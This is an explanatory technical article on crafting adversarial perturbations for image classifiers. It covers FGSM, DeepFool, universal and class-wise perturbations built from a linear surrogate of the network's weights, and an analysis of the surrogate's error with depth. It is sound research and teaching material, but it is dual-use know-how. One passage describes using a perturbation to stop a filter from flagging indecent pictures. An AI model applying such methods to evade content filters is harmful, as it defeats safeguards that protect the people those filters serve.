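# Linearising deep networks to craft adversarial perturbations: how linear surrogates are built and where they go wrong

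## Image classifiers, adversarial perturbations and the idea that networks are nearly linear

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, often too faint for a person to notice, that makes an image classifier assign the wrong label. Attackers usually find one by computing how the classifier's output responds to each pixel, then changing every pixel slightly in the direction that makes an error more likely. Because a deep neural network is nonlinear, this response differs from one image to the next. To avoid this, some methods replace the network, or part of the computation on it, with a linear substitute. For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the most damaging perturbation. How well that perturbation works on the real network depends on how much of the network's behaviour is linear.

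### What a classifier computes

The networks discussed here are mostly convolutional. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), dates the dominance of this design in computer vision to roughly 2012 to 2020, after which transformers took over. A good example is the VGG family, which Simonyan and Zisserman built for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and described in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014). The input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers in total.

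Most of the computation happens in linear layers. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by a fixed matrix of weights and adds a fixed vector of constants, the biases, which strictly make it affine. A convolution is also a linear layer. It slides a small filter, 3 by 3 in VGG, across the image and computes the dot product of the filter with the patch beneath it at each position.

Each hidden linear layer is followed by a ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This is the same as multiplying each number by a gate that is 1 if the number is positive and 0 if it is not. Without the ReLUs, depth would add very little, because two linear layers in a row are equivalent to a single linear layer whose matrix is the product of their matrices.

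VGG also shrinks its grid of signals at five points by pooling, which replaces each 2 by 2 window with one number. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a window holding 0, 1, 3 and 4. Max-pooling keeps the largest entry, 4, while average pooling would return 2. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) describes pooling as much like a convolution, but with some other function in place of the weighted sum. Average pooling is linear because it is still a weighted sum, with each weight fixed at one quarter, whereas max-pooling is nonlinear because the entry it keeps depends on the values in the window.

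The last linear layer produces 1,000 logits, one score per class. A final step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities without changing their order, so the predicted class is the one with the largest logit.

Attacking such a network requires knowing how its logits respond to the input. The Jacobian J(x) describes this response near an image x. It is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the input values, and for VGG it has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Backpropagation computes one row per pass by multiplying derivatives backwards through the layers. In a network made only of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, the logits at x + r equal the logits at x plus J(x)r exactly, as long as the perturbation r flips no gate and changes the winner in no pooling window. Once a gate flips or a winner changes, a different matrix applies. "Linear" here always refers to how the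 logits depend on the input values while the weights stay fixed, whereas some theories of training linearise a network in its weights.

### Many tiny changes

An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace it with another one, so attacks are usually limited by a budget, ε (epsilon). No single input value may change by more than ε, though all of them may change at once. Papers state ε either on the 0 to 255 scale of ordinary image files or on a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 scale is about 0.04 on the 0 to 1 scale.

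Adversarial examples, inputs altered in this way, are older than deep learning. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces them to work from 2004 on linear spam filters. It was more surprising when they were found in deep networks about a decade later, and researchers at first attributed them to the networks' extreme nonlinearity. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that the cause was instead the networks' linearity.

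Their argument concerns a single linear unit with weight vector w. Adding a perturbation η to the input changes the unit's score by the dot product w·η. Under the budget, the largest increase comes from raising every input with a positive weight by ε and lowering every input with a negative weight by ε, that is, from η = ε·sign(w). Each input then adds ε times the absolute value of its weight. If there are n inputs and the mean absolute weight is m, the score rises by

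ε × m × n.

For a fixed budget, the effect grows with n. If a unit reads every value of a 224 by 224 colour image, n is 150,528. With m at 0.01 and a budget of one step on the 0 to 255 scale, or 1/255, an average pixel value changes the score by about 0.00004, and the total change is about 5.9. If the score is a logit and the other logits do not change, the odds of that class against any other rise more than 300-fold. A budget of ten steps would move the score by 59. On a 28 by 28 greyscale image, with the same weights and the one-step budget, the score would move by 0.03.

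Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on the score, because its contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the expected dot product of zero-mean noise with any fixed vector is zero. In the example above, suppose every weight has absolute value 0.01 and each input value moves up or down by 1/255 at random. The score then typically shifts by about 0.015. The aligned shift is larger by a factor of 388, the square root of n.

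The argument assumes that m, the average magnitude of the weights, stays roughly the same as images get larger. If the weights shrank in proportion to 1/n, the total shift would not grow; if they shrank in proportion to 1/√n, it would still grow, but more slowly. Whether the label changes also depends on the size of the shift relative to the gap between the top two scores. So the calculation explains how a linear classifier can be fragile, but the fragility of any particular classifier still has to be measured. Goodfellow and colleagues measured it for a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images, and 99% after a perturbation with a budget of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale. That budget is large, but people can still read the digits.

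### One step or many

The step from linear units to deep networks was a conjecture. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers choose ReLUs and similar components because they behave in a nearly linear way, which makes training easier, and inferred that a perturbation computed as if the network were linear should do damage. This gave them the fast gradient sign method, FGSM:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L(x, y)).

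L is the loss, normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class y, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the input. For this loss, the gradient is a weighted sum of the rows of J(x). The weight of each row is the probability of its class, minus 1 for the true class. An FGSM step is therefore meant to lower the true class's logit and raise the others, especially those of the most probable classes. The step requires one backward pass.

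On handwritten digits with a budget of 0.25, FGSM drove a softmax classifier without hidden layers to an error rate of 99.9%. The logits of such a classifier are already linear in the input, so this result is little evidence about deep networks. Better evidence comes from the 89.4% error rate in the same setting for a maxout network, a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. A convolutional version reached 87.15% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with a budget of 0.1. Goodfellow and colleagues took these results as support for their view. The results do suggest that the slope at an image remains useful for perturbations up to the full budget. They don't show whether the slopes at two different images are similar, which is also necessary for a single linear map to stand in for the network.

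Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, split the single step into many. Their basic iterative method, also called I-FGSM in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), repeatedly computes the gradient at the current image, moves every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clips the values to stay within ε of the original and between 0 and 255. They used α = 1 and, for ε = 16, twenty steps.

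If a network were exactly linear and had two classes, the sign of the gradient would be the same everywhere, and twenty small steps would end up where one large step does. Kurakin and colleagues tested both attacks on Inception v3 with the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and the iterative method fooled the network more often than FGSM at every budget below 48. FGSM halved the accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but accuracy then stayed at about the same level until the budget reached 32. The gradient evidently changes direction along the way, so an attack benefits from recomputing it.

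### Counting successes

Those figures are error rates, or accuracies, measured against the true label. Work on linear surrogates more often reports the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted class changes when the perturbation is added, whether or not the original prediction was correct. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Gupta, Sinha and colleagues, 2019) reports that random perturbations fool a network on 8 to 10% of images, which provides a baseline for judging fooling rates.

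FGSM and its iterative version compute a new perturbation for each image, while a universal perturbation is meant to work on many images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) requires such a perturbation to stay within the budget and to change the predicted label of a randomly drawn image with at least a chosen probability. The paper's algorithm goes repeatedly through 10,000 training images. Whenever the current perturbation fails on an image, the algorithm adds the smallest change that pushes that image to the edge of its class. With a budget of 10 out of 255, the resulting perturbations fooled six ImageNet networks on between 77.8% and 93.7% of images not used to construct them. A class-wise universal perturbation only has to work on images from one class, so the attacker must know an image's class before choosing which perturbation to apply.

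Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the network. In a white-box attack, as NIST defines it, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and parameters, and can compute gradients directly. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on one network, the source, and tries it on another, the victim, whose weights may be secret. The universal perturbations transferred fairly well. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed one on VGG-19 that had a fooling rate of 77.8% on that network and at least 53.6% on each of the other five. Transfer need not be symmetric, though. The fooling rate was 64.0% from VGG-19 to VGG-F, a smaller network, but 42.1% from VGG-F to VGG-19.

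### The best perturbation of an affine classifier

Goodfellow's argument deals with one score. A classifier compares many, and an attacker only has to make some other class overtake the current one. Let class k have the score fₖ(x) = wₖ·x + bₖ, and let l be the class that the classifier predicts for x. A perturbation r brings class i level with class l when

(wᵢ − wₗ)·r = fₗ(x) − fᵢ(x).

The right-hand side is the lead that the attacker has to make up. The left-hand side is a dot product of the kind already met, with the difference of two weight vectors in place of w. Under a budget of ε its largest value is ε times the sum of the absolute entries of wᵢ − wₗ, a quantity known as the 1-norm, and the perturbation that attains it is ε·sign(wᵢ − wₗ). The smallest budget that reaches the boundary between the two classes is therefore

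distᵢ(x) = (fₗ(x) − fᵢ(x)) / ‖wᵢ − wₗ‖₁.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses this distance in the version of its attack that limits the change to each pixel. If there are three inputs, the weight difference is (0.5, −0.2, 0.3) and the lead is 0.2, then the 1-norm is 1, the distance is 0.2 and the perturbation is (0.2, −0.2, 0.2). To keep the Euclidean length small instead, an attacker would move along the weight difference, by about (0.26, −0.11, 0.16). That vector is shorter, but its first entry exceeds a per-pixel limit of 0.2.

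With many classes the attacker computes the distance for each and picks the smallest. The nearest class need not be the runner-up in score. A rival that trails by 2 with a 1-norm of 100 is at distance 0.02, while one that trails by 3 with a 1-norm of 300 is at 0.01. Writing t for the nearest class, the best perturbation under the budget is

r = ε·sign(wₜ − wₗ).

Ignoring the limits of the pixel range, this perturbation is optimal: if ε exceeds the distance to class t, it changes the label, and if ε is less than that distance, no perturbation within the budget can. The image affects only the choice of t, so once the two classes are fixed, the perturbation depends only on the weights.

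A deep network has weights in every layer and no single vector per class, so the formula needs substitutes for wₜ and wₗ. DeepFool uses rows of the Jacobian at the current image, moves to the boundary they predict, recomputes the rows there, and repeats until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that this greedy procedure is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, though in practice it found very small ones. It must also be rerun for every image. Gupta and colleagues wanted weight vectors that would work for all images, and took them from a single matrix, U, computed from the network's weights. But the network has a different Jacobian in every region of its input space, so it is unclear which single matrix should represent them all.

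## Building the linear surrogate and its matrix

Gupta and colleagues obtain their single matrix U by keeping all of the network's trained weights and removing the parts that make the network nonlinear. The resulting linear surrogate has logits Ux + b for every image x. Row k of U, written uₖ, corresponds to the weight vector wₖ in an affine classifier.

### Removing the nonlinear parts

Take a network with three linear layers and an activation function a between them. It computes

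F(x) = W₃ a(W₂ a(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

Without the activation function, the three layers collapse into one:

W₃(W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃ = W₃W₂W₁x + (W₃W₂b₁ + W₃b₂ + b₃).

U is the product W₃W₂W₁, and b is everything in the last bracket. Deeper networks work the same way, with more factors.

Pooling layers must be included in this product too. Average pooling has a fixed matrix but max-pooling does not, so Gupta and colleagues replace max-pooling with average pooling over the same windows. They replace five layers this way in VGG-16. The smaller networks in the same paper need no replacements, because the one for handwritten digits has no pooling layers and the one for CIFAR-10 already uses average pooling.

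In the surrogate, the biases affect only b. Every perturbation in this method depends on differences between rows of U, so an attacker can ignore b. In the original network, however, the biases help determine which gates are open and therefore affect the Jacobian J(x). Two networks with the same weights but different biases have the same U, even though they can respond quite differently to a perturbation.

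Deleting a ReLU is the same as fixing its gate at 1, so U is the Jacobian the network would have if every gate were open and every 2 by 2 pooling window passed on a quarter of each entry. There may be no real image that produces this pattern.

### A toy network

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and two classes, A and B, is small enough to work through by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

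score A = h₁ − 2h₂

score B = 0.

Without the ReLUs, score A becomes (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ − x₂) = −x₁ + 3x₂. U's row for A is therefore (−1, 3), and its row for B is (0, 0). To lower A's score relative to B's within a budget of ε, an attacker adds the perturbation ε·(+1, −1), which reduces the surrogate's score for A by 4ε.

At x = (2, 1), the inputs to the hidden units are both positive, 3 and 1, and the surrogate and the network both give A a score of 1. At x = (1, 2), the inputs are 3 and −1. The network's second ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so A scores 3. The surrogate multiplies the −1 by −2 instead, so A scores 3 + 2 = 5. The gradients for A also differ at this point, where the network's is (1, 1).

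### Batch normalisation, skip connections and response normalisation

Gupta and colleagues define their construction for a plain chain of weights, biases and activations. Of the five ImageNet networks they attack, only VGG-16 fits that description once its pooling is linear. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 also have batch normalisation and skip connections, while CaffeNet and VGG-F have local response normalisation. The paper does not mention any of these components.

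Batch normalisation turns out to be harmless. It shifts and rescales each signal to a standard mean and spread. During training it takes the mean and variance from the current batch of images, so the output for one image depends on the others. At test time Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, use fixed values estimated from the training data instead. A signal y then becomes

z = c·y + d, with c = γ/σ and d = β − γμ/σ,

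where μ and σ are the stored mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are two numbers learned in training. (In practice σ includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero.) This is an affine step, so it can merge with the linear layer before it. *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) gives the rule: each weight w that feeds the signal becomes c·w, and the bias b becomes c·b + d. Suppose y = 3x₁ − x₂ + 4, with γ = 2, σ = 4, μ = 6 and β = 1. Then c is 0.5, d is −2, and z = 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. The scale c enters U, while d affects only the constant term. The one trap is that the software has to run in test mode. In training mode, batch normalisation would take its mean and variance from whatever input the attacker happened to use, and U would change with that input.

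A skip connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output. If the layers inside the block collapse into a matrix M, the whole block has the matrix M + I, where I is the identity matrix. Two blocks in a row give

(M₂ + I)(M₁ + I) = M₂M₁ + M₂ + M₁ + I,

so the U of a ResNet adds up the contributions of every route through the network, including the routes that bypass most of its layers. Where a block changes the size of the signal, ResNets put a small convolution on the skip connection. That convolution is linear and simply takes the place of I.

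Yan and Tian (2025), in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, spell out some of the steps that Gupta and colleagues leave implicit. They write batch normalisation at test time as a diagonal matrix plus a shift, and they count ResNets among the networks whose sensitivity the linear layers control. Their attack also passes the perturbation through the linear layers alone, but it finds the perturbation by iterative search instead of a closed-form formula.

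Local response normalisation cannot be written as a matrix, because it divides each signal by a quantity that grows with the squares of the signals in neighbouring channels. An attacker could delete the layer or replace it with its slope around a zero signal. Both choices lead to the same perturbation, because around zero the divisor is constant, and dividing all of U by one positive number does not change any signs. If the attacker leaves the layer in place, the derivative varies with the input, so there is no single U. Gupta and colleagues do not specify what they did for CaffeNet and VGG-F, so anyone repeating those two experiments has to guess.

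Other parts of a typical classifier need no special treatment. Dropout, which switches off random signals during training, does nothing at test time. Simonyan and Zisserman subtract the average training colour from every pixel before the first layer, which changes only b. Some implementations also divide each colour channel by a constant. This scales each column of U by a positive number, which again doesn't change the signs.

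### Computing U by backpropagation

The most direct way to find U is to write every layer as a matrix and multiply the matrices. For a convolution, the matrix repeats the filter's weights in shifted positions. The first convolution of VGG-16 turns 150,528 input values into 64 grids of 224 by 224, or 3,211,264 numbers. Its filters have only 1,728 weights, but the full matrix has about 483 billion entries and would take up nearly two terabytes at four bytes per entry. Almost all the entries are zero, and software can skip those, but the product fills up with nonzero entries as more layers are included.

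Gupta and colleagues avoid the multiplication by differentiating. The derivative of Ux + b with respect to x is U for every x, so backpropagation returns one row of U per pass, just as it does for J(x). For row k, the pass starts from a vector with a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. Each backward step stores only a vector, and the software applies each layer's operation without writing out its matrix.

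In the toy network, the pass for class A starts from (1, 0). The output layer turns this into (1, −2), A's weights on the two hidden units. The first layer then gives 1·(1, 1) − 2·(1, −1) = (−1, 3), the same row as before.

The procedure takes one forward pass on a random input, followed by one backward pass per class. The input's values don't affect the matrix, so a black image would work just as well. Comparing the matrices from two different inputs is therefore a simple way to check an implementation. If they differ by more than rounding error, the network still contains a nonlinear layer. Another likely bug comes from PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library, which adds each new gradient to the stored one unless the programmer clears it between passes. If the gradient isn't cleared, row 10 of the matrix will be the sum of the correct rows 1 to 10.

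Each backward sweep yields one row of the matrix. According to Margossian (2018), in *A Review of Automatic Differentiation and its Efficient Implementation*, a sweep takes at most four times as much arithmetic as evaluating the function. Computing all 1,000 rows for ImageNet therefore takes at most about as much arithmetic as classifying 4,000 images. Forward-mode differentiation yields one column per sweep, so it would need 150,528 sweeps.

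For VGG-16 on ImageNet, U is the same size as J(x), 1,000 by 150,528. It has about 150 million entries, slightly more than VGG-16's 138 million parameters, and takes up about 600 megabytes at four bytes per entry. For CIFAR-10, with ten classes and 3,072 input values, U has only 30,720 entries.

### One perturbation for each class

The best perturbation of an affine classifier, ε·sign(wₜ − wₗ), depends on the image through the nearest class t. To remove that dependence, Gupta and colleagues replace wₜ with the average weight vector of all the classes other than l. With K classes, the perturbation for class j is

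rⱼ = ε·sign( Σᵢ≠ⱼ uᵢ/(K − 1) − uⱼ ).

A simpler expression gives the same result. Let ū be the mean of all K rows, including row j. The rows other than j add up to Kū − uⱼ, so the expression inside the sign is

(Kū − uⱼ)/(K − 1) − uⱼ = (K/(K − 1))·(ū − uⱼ).

The factor K/(K − 1) is positive and cannot change a sign, which leaves

rⱼ = ε·sign(ū − uⱼ).

The attacker raises an input value if class j weights it less than the average class does, and lowers it if class j weights it more. In the toy network, ū is (−0.5, 1.5). Subtracting A's row from ū gives (0.5, −1.5), whose signs are (+1, −1), as before.

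This form is closely related to FGSM, whose loss gradient sums the rows of J(x), each weighted by its class probability, less 1 for the true class. If we replace J(x) with U and give every class probability 1/K, that gradient equals ū − uⱼ. The class-wise perturbation is therefore an FGSM step on the surrogate under these assumptions.

The method also cannot produce one perturbation for all classes, because the differences ū − uⱼ sum to zero over the classes. An input value that goes up for some classes must therefore go down for others. With two classes, the perturbations are exact opposites, and in the toy network the perturbation against B is ε·(−1, +1).

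An attacker who needs the perturbation for only one class does not have to compute all of U. A backward pass can start from any vector. If the vector's jth entry is 1/K − 1 and all its other entries are 1/K, a single pass returns ū − uⱼ.

The formula rests on two approximations. One is aiming at the average of the other classes instead of the nearest, which can weaken the attack even when the classifier is linear. Suppose the predicted class has the row (0, 0) and its two rivals have the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). The average rival is (0.5, 0.5), so the perturbation is ε·(1, 1), and each rival gains only ε on the predicted class. Aiming at the first rival alone, with ε·(1, −1), would gain it 3ε. If that rival trails by 0.3, the attacker needs a budget of 0.3 when aiming at the average, but only 0.1 when aiming at the rival. Still, at least one rival gains as much as the average does, so a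 large enough budget will change the label on a linear classifier unless the predicted class's row equals the average.

The other approximation uses the surrogate's weights in place of the network's local slopes. Either approximation can be made without the other. Gupta and colleagues also tested the average alone, recomputing the rows of J(x) at each image, and on VGG-16 it weakened the attack much less than the switch to U did. They do not report the reverse combination, in which an attacker would use rows of U but aim at the nearest class for each image.

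### What the attacker has to know

To compute the perturbation, the attacker needs the source network's architecture and weights and the image's class, but no images. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the need for the true class as a limitation. It matters less when the attacker has both the image and the weights, since a single forward pass gives the class the network predicts. The predicted class is also more useful than the true class, because if the network already misclassifies the image, a perturbation built for the true class lowers a logit that was not the highest.

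Some attackers don't need to know the image's class. For example, someone who wants to stop a filter from flagging indecent pictures can add the perturbation for the "indecent" class to every upload. On a linear classifier, this lowers that class's score relative to the average of the others, whatever the picture shows.

### Fast Feature Fool, an iterative alternative

Before this method, Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, had presented what they described as the first universal perturbation computed without training data. It works very differently. They feed the perturbation r into the network by itself, with no image, and adjust it until the convolutional layers respond as strongly as possible. The aim is to flood the network with spurious signals that drown out those from a real image. The loss is

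−log( ā₁(r) × ā₂(r) × … ),

where āᵢ(r) is the average output of convolutional layer i after its ReLU. Mopuri and Garg found that a product works better than a sum. The logarithm helps to explain why, because it divides each layer's gradient by that layer's current average output, and the layers that respond least get the strongest push.

This loss still contains the ReLUs and has no closed-form minimum, so Mopuri and Garg minimise it with Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser. They start from random values between −10 and 10, on the 0 to 255 scale, and clip the values to the budget of 10 after each step. Most values soon stick at the limit, where further steps have no effect, so the procedure shrinks the perturbation to between −5 and 5 every 300 steps. It stops when the loss levels off or the fooling rate on 1,000 held-out images peaks.

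Gupta and colleagues object that a method that uses those held-out images to decide when to stop is not entirely data-free. Their method has no stopping rule or learning rate, and uses no images until the attack. However, Fast Feature Fool makes one perturbation for all classes, so its user doesn't need to know an image's class.

Mopuri and Garg timed their method, Fast Feature Fool, on a TITAN X graphics card. It took 69 seconds for VGG-F, 54 for CaffeNet and 128 for GoogLeNet. The data-driven algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, with 10,000 training images, took about 3,500 to 13,800 seconds on the same networks, or 50 to 108 times as long. Gupta and colleagues then ran the Fast Feature Fool code against their own method, also on a TITAN X, and reported that theirs was "orders of magnitude faster" and finished within seconds. They do not specify whether that time covers one class,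 which takes one backward pass, or all 1,000, which take a thousand. An attacker computes a universal perturbation once and then reuses it, so saving a minute matters little unless the weights keep changing, as they do during training.

A more practical benefit of working without data may be that the fooling rate changes less when the target network was trained on a different dataset. Mopuri and Garg tested perturbations computed on ImageNet networks on networks of the same or nearly the same design trained on Places-205, a collection of scene photographs. The fooling rate of the data-driven perturbations changed by 19 to 30 percentage points, and that of the data-free Fast Feature Fool by 4 to 19. Gupta and colleagues cite this work to argue that even an attacker who has the training data might choose not to use it. They did not repeat the test with their own perturbations, so for the linear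 surrogate the advantage is only a plausible guess.

The extra computation in Fast Feature Fool raises the fooling rate on some networks. With the same budget of 10, it fooled VGG-F on 82% of images, compared with 52% for the class-wise perturbations. But on VGG-16 the two were almost level, at 47% and 46%.

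## The error from deleting the activations

### The same product with and without gates

A layer of ReLUs multiplies the vector of signals by a diagonal matrix with the layer's gates on the diagonal. Let Dᵢ(x) be this gate matrix for hidden layer i at image x. For a network with two hidden layers and no pooling, the chain rule gives

J(x) = W₃ D₂(x) W₂ D₁(x) W₁.

The surrogate's matrix, U = W₃W₂W₁, is the same product with both gate matrices replaced by the identity.

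*A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) derives the region around x where J(x) remains valid. Each hidden unit contributes one linear inequality, which holds as long as the unit stays on the same side of zero as at x. Together the inequalities define a polytope, a region with flat sides, that contains x. For every image z in this region, the logits are exactly J(x)z + a(x), where a(x) collects the biases that pass through the open gates. The number of such regions is finite but grows exponentially with the size of the network.

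U is guaranteed to be exact only in a region where every gate is open, and a network may have no such region. For example, a network that adds two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), computes the absolute value of its input x, with slope −1 on the left of 0 and +1 on the right. Deleting the ReLUs gives U = x − x, which is 0 everywhere. The two gates are never open together, and U's slope is wrong on both sides of 0.

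In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) use the all-open product as a warm-up before deriving their attack on ReLU networks. They note that every ReLU is active if the input, hidden weights and biases are all positive, but that this condition usually doesn't hold. For the attack, they set the weights leaving each inactive unit to zero, which gives J(x). They recompute J(x) after every small step because the new image may activate different ReLUs.

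### Open and closed paths

The two matrices are easier to compare path by path. A path starts at one input value, passes through one unit in each hidden layer and ends at one class. Its contribution is the product of the weights along it. For a ReLU network, *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) gives the derivative of a class score with respect to an input value as the sum of these products over all paths between the two whose gates are all open. U sums the same products over every path, open or closed.

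The toy network from the previous section has two paths from each input to class A. From x₁, the path through h₁ contributes 1 and the path through h₂ contributes −2. From x₂, the corresponding paths contribute 1 and 2. Adding the two contributions for each input gives class A's row of U, (−1, 3). At x = (1, 2) the gate of h₂ is closed, so only the paths through h₁ remain and the gradient is (1, 1).

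In a deep network, closed paths can far outnumber open ones. If half the gates are open in each of VGG-16's fifteen layers of ReLUs, and open gates are spread evenly over the paths, only one path in 32,768 is open.

The error can also be split up by layer. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, compare the gradients at two images by changing the gates one layer at a time. The same trick works for comparing U with J(x). With two hidden layers,

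U − J(x) = W₃(I − D₂)W₂W₁ + W₃D₂W₂(I − D₁)W₁.

The first term contains the paths that are closed in layer 2, whatever their gate in layer 1, and the second contains those open in layer 2 but closed in layer 1. Every closed path is therefore counted exactly once, in the term for its last closed gate. The toy network has only one hidden layer, so its error at (1, 2) is the single term −2·(1, −1) = (−2, 2), which equals (−1, 3) − (1, 1).

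### The error at one unit

Suppose the input z of a single ReLU follows a standard normal distribution. Deleting the ReLU makes no difference when z is positive. When z is negative, the unit outputs z instead of 0. The squared error is therefore z² when z is negative and 0 otherwise, and its mean is 0.5.

A better affine approximation exists. Bibi, Alfadly and Ghanem (2018), in *Analytic Expressions for Probabilistic Moments of PL-DNN with Gaussian Input*, derive the mean output of a ReLU under normal input, here 1/√(2π) or about 0.40, and its mean square, here 0.5. From these two numbers it follows that the best affine fit is z/2 + 0.40, with a mean squared error of 0.09. The error of 0.5 from deleting the ReLU therefore has three parts:

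- 0.16 because the constant 0.40 is missing
- 0.25 because the slope is 1 instead of ½
- 0.09 because the ReLU has a bend, which no affine function can reproduce.

An attacker can ignore the first part, since constants only change b. The second part may not matter either. If every unit in a plain chain of L layers should have slope ½, the corrected matrix is U/2^L. Its entries have the same signs as those of U, so the perturbation doesn't change.

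But this only works if the same factor applies to every unit in a layer. If a unit's input is normally distributed, whatever its mean, the slope of the best affine fit equals the share of inputs for which the unit is on. Suppose h₁ in the toy network is on for 90% of images and h₂ for 10%. Their slopes should then be 0.9 and 0.1, which makes the corrected row for A 0.9·(1, 1) − 0.2·(1, −1) = (0.7, 1.1), whereas U's row is (−1, 3). The x₁ entries have opposite signs, so the best perturbation changes.

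How much units differ in how often they are on depends on the architecture. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) examined untrained, fully connected networks with random weights. On average, units were on for half of the inputs, but by layer 50 of a plain network each unit was either always on or always off. With batch normalisation, most units in that layer were on for about half of the inputs. Batch normalisation therefore made the units in these untrained networks more alike, and deleting the ReLUs does least harm to the signs when units are alike.

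The inputs to a unit in a trained network need not be normally distributed. *From Alexnet to Transformers* (2023) proposes an affinity score that measures how close an activation function is to an affine one on the inputs it receives. A high score would not be enough to justify deleting the activation, though, because a ReLU is affine on its inputs both when the unit is always on and when it is always off. Deleting the ReLU is harmless in the first case, but in the second it replaces a constant output of 0 with a signal that the original network never passes on.

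Skip connections also prevent the factor of one half from cancelling, because the factor applies to the layers inside a block (the residual branch) but not to the skip connection. Omitting it changes their relative weight and can reverse the sign of the slope. For example, a block that computes x − 1.5·ReLU(x) has a slope of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 without the ReLU, but an average slope of 1 − 0.75 = +0.25 if the ReLU's average slope is ½. In a network of many blocks, a path through k ReLUs should carry a factor of (½)^k. U gives every path a factor of 1, so it overweights the paths through the most layers. Some later attacks correct this by rescaling the residual branches.

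### How the error grows with depth

The 0.09 left over at one unit is small, but it compounds. Take a plain network with L layers of ReLUs and random weights that average zero, and suppose that each gate is open with probability p, independently of the weights and of the other gates. Let M be the number of paths from one input value to one class. The products along two different paths are uncorrelated, because the paths differ in at least one weight and that weight averages zero. If each product has variance v, an entry of U has variance Mv. An entry of J(x) includes only the open paths, a fraction p to the power L of the total, so its variance is pᴸMv. The covariance between the two entries comes from the paths they share, which are again the open ones, and is also pᴸMv. The correlation is therefore

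pᴸ / √(pᴸ) = p to the power L/2.

In wide networks this is also roughly the cosine of the angle between a row of U and the corresponding row of J(x). A cosine of 1 means the rows point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

| Layers of ReLUs | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 15 | 0.45 | 0.006 | 0.00003 |

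The networks that Gupta and colleagues attack have three such layers for handwritten digits, five for CIFAR-10 and, in the case of VGG-16, fifteen.

If the entries of both rows are roughly normal and few gates flip, the cosine is the fraction of the change in score that remains when an attacker steps along the signs of U's row instead of taking a step of the same size along the signs of J(x)'s row. With half the gates open, this fraction is 71% for one layer and about 0.6% for fifteen layers, as in a random network as deep as VGG-16. For an image with 150,528 input values, random noise of the same size typically has 0.3% of the effect and can raise or lower the score, so at that depth the surrogate would hardly be better than noise.

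At a single image, independent gates accurately describe a random ReLU network. *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains why. The weights and biases are as likely to be positive as negative, so the input to each unit is too, whatever the image. Flipping the signs of weights at random leaves their distribution unchanged, and this symmetry makes the gates in different layers independent. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* restates this result: at one input, the output of a random ReLU network has the same distribution as that of a deep linear network in which each hidden signal is dropped with probability ½. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) makes the same replacement for networks with symmetric biases, and also handles units whose input is exactly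 zero.

These results concern one image at a time, but the surrogate has to work for all images, so the similarity of the Jacobians at different images also matters. Balduzzi and colleagues show that in a plain random network with L layers, the correlation between the gradients at two inputs is ½ to the power L, assuming that half the units in each layer are on for each input and a quarter are on for both. Their experiments fit this assumption on average when the network has batch normalisation. Without it, different inputs increasingly activate the same units as depth grows.

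Their result helps explain the low cosines in the table. If many vectors of equal length all have cosine c with one another, the direction that best represents them is their average, which has cosine √c with each. Here c is ½ to the power L, and √c equals the cosine between U and J(x). So in this model no single matrix has a better direction than U, and U's cosine with each Jacobian is low because the Jacobians at different inputs have low cosines with one another.

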